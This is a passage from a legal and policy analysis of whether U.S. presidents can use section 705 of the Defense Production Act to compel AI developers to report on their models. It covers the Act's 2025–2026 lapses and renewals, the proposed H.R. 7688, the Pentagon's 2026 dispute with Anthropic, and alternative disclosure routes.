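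Republican unease about section 705 was older than that. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained about the collection of industrial data in peacetime and told agencies not to use subpoenas, search warrants or other intrusive methods under section 705 for one data program without a president's specific approval (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

Other Republicans wanted to use the DPA more. At the hearing where she criticized the AI reports, McMorris Rodgers also complained that Biden had not used the Act to speed up environmental permits for chip production, so her objection was partly to his priorities. Mehra was more consistent. She thought Biden had exceeded the Act by using it for infant formula and planning for future pandemics, but she also faulted Trump's 2020 order on meat plants, because people could eat other food. She accepted both presidents' use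 of the Act for vaccines.

Trump's second term tested the critics' arguments. On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked the AI order, he declared an energy emergency and told agencies to recommend uses of the DPA where they thought it necessary. In March he invoked the Act to expand mineral production. In July the Defense Department used it to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths miner, in a deal that was set to make the government the company's largest shareholder.

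Someone who opposed the AI reports because they produced nothing could accept all of this without contradiction, since mines, power plants and magnet factories do increase supply. Someone who thought the Act was only for temporary emergencies would find it harder to accept. Dependence on foreign minerals has lasted for decades, so Mace's complaint that AI was not a temporary emergency applies to minerals too. The National Taxpayers Union's fear of central planning applies more strongly to a government shareholding than to a questionnaire.

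In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to get Anthropic's model without its restrictions, a far heavier demand than a quarterly report. This is the hardest case for Biden's critics, because anyone who believed in 2023 that the Act did not reach AI companies should have opposed him. Mace, Cruz and Rounds objected when a Democrat was president, so we can't tell from their statements whether they would apply the same limits to Trump. Connolly's argument on the other side has the same weakness, because a president of either party could use it to act whenever Congress was slow.

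### The revocation, the rule and the data

The comment period for the 2024 proposed rule closed on 11 October, 25 days before the election. BIS then had just over three months to answer the comments and issue a final rule before Trump took office, but did not do so.

Trump had promised to scrap Biden's AI policies. In his last week in office, Biden signed another AI order, this one to speed up data center construction, and Republicans told Bloomberg Government that it matched some of their goals (*GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden’s AI and Energy Order*, 2025). The trade association NetChoice, in *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, welcomed the order's intentions as a change from "previous Biden orders that restricted AI development" but disliked the conditions attached.

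On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order, one of 78 presidential actions he canceled in a single document, with no separate explanation for AI. He gave his reasons three days later in a second order, on what he called removing barriers to American leadership in AI. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, reported that he wanted AI "free from ideological bias".

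In the second order, Trump described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. He told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House said that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that develop and use AI. In the order, Trump adopted the critics' argument about innovation, for which they had little evidence, but not their original argument that Biden had exceeded his powers under the DPA.

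The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect AI reports but did not change section 705 or BIS's general survey rules. The 2024 proposed rule had never been binding, and BIS was no longer under orders to finalize it.

Trump did not tell Commerce to return or destroy the answers to the January 2024 survey. Section 705(d) still protects them, because the protection depends on how the government obtained the information, not on whether the order is still in force. BIS has published no findings from the survey. Federal agencies generally can't destroy records without an approved schedule, so the answers are probably still in the department's files. They describe models and plans from early 2024, which developers have since replaced, but a thief could still use what they reveal about a company's security.

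## Could a president use the power on AI developers again?

Yes, a president could use the power again as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not change section 705, so he or a later president could send AI developers another compulsory questionnaire without asking Congress. However, most of the Act, including section 705, will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again.

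### What a new survey would need

A new survey would not need a new executive order. President Obama's 2012 order still gives the Secretary of Commerce the section 705 power and requires the department to analyze the industrial base. Biden's order added a deadline, a list of subjects and reporting thresholds, all of which a secretary could choose alone. In practice, a secretary would want the president's approval first, because Trump's policy since January 2025 has been to remove burdens on AI developers.

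BIS would then have to define the survey's scope and purpose. That would be easier than it was in 2023, because the Defense Department has since bought commercial AI models and fought publicly over the terms. BIS could say it wanted to know which developers could supply the military, how much computing power they had, and how well they protected their model weights. A survey meant only to find dangerous models would be harder to justify under section 705.

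BIS would also have to check that it didn't already have adequate data. The answers to the January 2024 survey are too old to prevent a new one. Developers now publish a lot about their safety tests, but much less about their computing clusters and security. If a company objected to repeating what it had already published, BIS could drop those questions and keep the rest.

The White House budget office would have to approve the form if BIS sent it to ten or more companies. Sending it to only nine to avoid this would be risky, because the office's regulations presume that a survey of most of an industry goes to at least ten companies. For a single questionnaire, BIS could probably rely on its existing approval for industrial base surveys.

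BIS is still running surveys of this kind. On 16 November 2026, the Defense Department announced that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations on what holds back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America. An AI survey would be much smaller, but it would probably reach more than the 15 companies BIS allowed for in 2024. Training runs of 10^26 operations were rare then and are now ordinary for leading developers, so BIS would have to raise the threshold or accept more respondents.

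Requiring quarterly reports would take more work, because BIS would have to propose a rule, take comments for at least 30 days and answer them. It could reuse much of the 2024 text, but the old comments concerned an earlier generation of models and an industry that has since changed, so it would be wise to seek new ones.

### When the Act expires

Congress let most of the Act lapse on 30 September 2025. In *Defense Production Act Lapse*, the law firm Haynes Boone linked this to a continuing debate over the statute's scope and possible reforms. The firm expected the loss of the Title I priority power to affect government contractors most. Section 705 lapsed too, because it is not one of the four sections exempt from the sunset clause (U.S. Code, *Termination of chapter*).

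The gap lasted six weeks. On 12 November 2025, Trump signed a law that funded most agencies until 30 January 2026 and extended various other laws, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The law also revived the DPA until the same day. On 18 December 2025, another law moved the expiry to 30 September 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter*.

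The latest extension, in Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), is shorter. It moves the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap funding bill containing the extension by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September. Trump signed the bill the next day. The large majorities are weak evidence of support for the DPA, since members were voting on money for the whole government.

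The Act has lapsed before. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, including an earlier one from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. The notes in the U.S. Code point to a third. The Act expired on 1 March 1992, and Congress did not renew it until 28 October. Congress backdated that renewal to March, as it had also backdated the 1991 renewal.

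Even if Congress revived the Act and backdated it to cover a lapse, prosecutors could not punish a company for having ignored a survey during that lapse, because the Constitution forbids Congress to make an act a crime after the fact. But BIS could send the questions again once the Act was back in force, so a company that refused to answer during a short lapse would gain little more than a delay.

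### Would the power outlast the Act by two years?

Section 705(a) has its own time limit, which conflicts with the sunset clause. According to FindLaw's text, the president may obtain information while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". If that phrase applies as written, a lapse on 11 December 2026 would leave the power in force until 11 December 2028, about six weeks before Trump's term ends.

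The government would have a respectable argument for this reading. The two-year phrase has an effect only after the Act has expired, so a court that ended the power on the day of expiry would make the phrase meaningless. Courts try to avoid making statutory language meaningless. They also often let a specific provision prevail over a general one, and the two-year phrase deals with a single power, while the sunset clause covers nearly all of three titles.

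A company would answer that Congress exempted four sections from the sunset clause and could have exempted section 705 too, but didn't. If all of section 705 has terminated, so has the sentence containing the two-year phrase. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

Even if the government won that argument, the power would cover less than it does now. The information must still serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, and little would be left to administer once Titles I and III had lapsed. The phrase was probably meant to let officials finish existing matters, such as finding out whether a company had broken price controls or ignored a priority order before the Act expired, and two years would give them time to do so. The Ninth Circuit upheld the demand for Westside Ford's records after price controls had ended, although the rest of the Act was still in force.

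A new AI survey would not complete work already begun. BIS could cite the sentence about industry studies that Congress added in 2003 and argue that a study does not require an active priority order or subsidy. But Congress presented that sentence as a clarification, and a court might well conclude that studying industry's ability to support a lapsed program does not help administer anything.

The penalties and the secrecy rule may not last as long as the power itself, because the two-year phrase appears in subsection (a), which contains the power, but not in the subsections that punish refusal and protect answers. A judge who ruled that the power was still in force would probably rule the same for the rest of section 705, since Congress is unlikely to have wanted companies to hand over secrets without protection. But no developer would want to risk its security plans on that prediction.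 It could reasonably refuse to answer until a court had ruled, or first ask BIS for a written promise of confidentiality.

Companies would still have a reason to comply, because the Act's protection for those that obey an invalid rule does not expire. Apart from the danger of a leak, a company that answered a survey during the two years would therefore risk less than one that refused.

The two-year phrase is a poor basis for a new questionnaire and a worse one for quarterly reports. It might help BIS finish a survey it had already sent, because the companies' duty to answer would have arisen while the Act was in force.

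### What H.R. 7688 would change

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would provide a longer renewal, keeping the Act in force until 30 September 2031. Members introduced it on 25 February, and the Financial Services Committee approved an amended version on 15 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2026), by 41 votes to none. The Congressional Research Service reported on 13 August that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If H.R. 7688 doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

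The bill would keep the core of section 705 but renumber it as section 305. It would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for people who refuse to supply information and for officials who disclose confidential answers. The increase may change less than it seems to, because a general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, sets higher maximum fines for federal offenses than many older statutes do. For an offense of this grade, it already appears to allow $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company.

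The bill would also stop the president from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines as information whose loss or disclosure could cause a person substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Most questions about AI would be unaffected, because the size of a cluster or the result of a red-team test is not personal. But BIS might have difficulty asking for the names and backgrounds of employees with access to a developer's model weights, which would be reasonable to request if the concern is espionage. It could still ask how many people had access and how the company vetted them.

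A new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would study how technologies such as AI, biotechnology and semiconductors affect work essential to national defense. It would sit under the Defense Production Act Committee, an existing interagency group. The Congressional Research Service doesn't describe any power for the subcommittee to question companies. But the subcommittee's studies would give BIS a reason to conduct an AI survey, because the subcommittee would need facts about the industry and BIS knows how to collect them.

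Another part of H.R. 7688 would add public health emergency preparedness and response to the definition of national defense, which is the bill's most useful change for a future AI survey. Red-team results on biological weapons were the hardest item to fit within section 705 in 2023. Under the new definition, the government could directly justify asking for them as preparation for a deliberate epidemic. The question would still have to help officials administer the Act or study an industry, but the argument for it would be much shorter.

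The bill would also weaken the case for recurring reports by abolishing the annual report on offsets in arms deals, the closest existing example of regular peacetime reporting under the Act. A president who wanted quarterly AI reports could no longer cite it as a current practice.

H.R. 7688 would also add emergency conditions to Title I. The president could use the priority power only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary had determined. These conditions would not apply to surveys, so a president could still send AI developers a questionnaire without an emergency.

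### The threat against Anthropic

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop its restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. The day before the deadline, Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Hegseth threatened to use the DPA if the company refused. He also threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which was hard to reconcile with using a law for obtaining things the military needs.

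Anthropic refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the supply-chain label. He did not use the DPA, so no court has decided whether he could have.

Hegseth was almost certainly thinking of Title I, because section 705 could not have given him what he wanted. Under section 705, the Defense Department or BIS could have asked Anthropic how it enforced its restrictions, which of them were in the contract and which in the model, and how long it would take to supply a version without them. Anthropic would have had to answer, but it could have kept selling the same product.

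Title I would have required Anthropic to perform a contract, which raises questions that a survey doesn't, such as whether the government can use a priority order to rewrite the terms of a sale. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer is unwilling to meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were regular terms, and that a Claude without them was a product it had never sold. The government could have replied that the rule on terms covers matters such as price and delivery, and that Anthropic was already supplying the model.

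The answer might depend on whether the restrictions were in a contract or in the model's training. Removing a contract clause would not change the model, but retraining the model to stop refusing certain requests would mean making a new product. A power to put one order ahead of another does not obviously include a power to redesign the goods. Retraining would also raise the free speech questions that Rozenshtein considered unsettled.

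Scarcity could also matter. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, a president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. This requirement did not apply to the 2023 order's questionnaire, although critics objected that AI was not scarce. That objection would be stronger against an order that rationed computing power among developers. It would probably not have helped Anthropic, because a demand about one company's contract does not control a whole market.

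H.R. 7688 would have made Hegseth's threat harder, but not impossible, to carry out. The order would have had to address an emergency, but presidents keep dozens of declared national emergencies in force at a time, and a determined president could declare another.

The dispute gives BIS a clear reason to conduct a future survey of which developers could supply the military and on what terms. It also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they write. An answer describing how to remove a model's restrictions could help the government draft a Title I order, and Section 705(d) would not prevent that use.

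### Trump's claim that he already has the power

*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Trump himself was saying that the DPA and existing national security laws already gave the government power to rein in AI threats. Experts cautioned that nobody had tested such laws against the most advanced models. In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, Republicans had argued that the Act had nothing to do with AI.

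Trump seems to have cited the DPA mainly as a reason not to make new rules, and he was not proposing to question developers. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that in the same week he called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". A few days later, he promised to "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, reported that he also pointed to the existing justice system.

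His claim described the law too broadly. Section 705 only lets officials ask about a dangerous model. A president might try to use the allocation power in Title I to cut off a developer's supply of chips or computing time, arguing that national defense needed them elsewhere, but that would be drastic and untested. Nothing in the Act plainly authorizes an order to switch a model off.

The statement still matters for reporting, because if Trump can use the Act to deal with AI threats, he can surely use it to collect information about them. His administration would find it awkward to argue later that a Democratic president's survey fell outside the Act, and Republicans in Congress would find it harder to call such a survey illegal. But the statement isn't an order, and a court would interpret section 705 for itself, whatever a president had said.

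### Other ways to get the information

Trump has sought federal information about AI models by means other than the Defense Production Act. His order of 11 December 2025, which mainly targeted state AI laws, told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. One law it might override is a California law of September 2025, which requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

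The order left the FCC to decide who would have to disclose what, and did not itself require any developer to report. The FCC's authority to require such disclosure is doubtful. It regulates communication by wire and radio under a 1934 law that does not mention AI models, and since *Loper Bright* a court would interpret that law without deferring to the agency. An advantage of a disclosure standard over a section 705 survey is that the public could read the disclosures.

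In June 2026, Trump signed an order that provided for a voluntary government review of AI models, with no penalty for developers that stay out. The administration has not published the framework for the review, so outsiders can't tell what companies hand over, what officials test or what happens when a model does badly.

A voluntary review can go deeper than a survey because officials may be able to test a model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its own tests. Ball and Frazier doubted that the DPA could force a company to submit a model for such testing. But a developer has less reason to volunteer if it has something to hide. Section 705(d) also would not cover information supplied in a voluntary review, so the company would have to rely on the general laws that protect business secrets.

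The government could combine the two approaches, much as Commerce did with chipmakers in 2021. A president could invite AI developers to a voluntary review and reserve a section 705 survey for those that declined. The threat of a survey would be less effective if the Act had lapsed.

Export controls have the heaviest penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can require an exporter to apply for a license, describe the transaction and keep records. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS extended these controls to the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold it had used for AI reporting. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would rescind the rule.

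Despite those penalties, export controls cannot fully replace section 705, because they apply only when someone sends a controlled item abroad or shares controlled technology with a foreign person. A developer that trains a model in Texas and keeps the weights there has exported nothing, so it would not need to apply for a license, and BIS would learn little about its red-team tests through licensing.

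Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has made its own disclosure proposal. The proposal requires nobody to report and carries no penalty unless the government adopts it.

| Route | Who must report | Legal basis | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New section 705 survey | Any company that BIS selects | DPA, while in force | Up to $10,000 under section 705, a year in prison, or both; contempt for defying a court order |
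| Federal disclosure standard, December 2025 order | Nobody yet; the FCC would decide | Uncertain; the FCC's existing powers or a new law | None yet |
| Voluntary model review, June 2026 order | Nobody | Agreement by the company | None |
| Export controls | Exporters of controlled items | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for willful violations |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | Nobody unless the government adopts it | None yet | None yet |

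A section 705 survey is the only federal route in the table that could now make a developer describe a model it had trained and kept in the United States. Congress could create a better route by passing a law that named the companies, the subjects and the penalty. The December 2025 order asked Trump's advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for a national AI framework. Until such a law exists, a president who wants compulsory answers will have to use the DPA, which will be possible only if Congress has renewed it.
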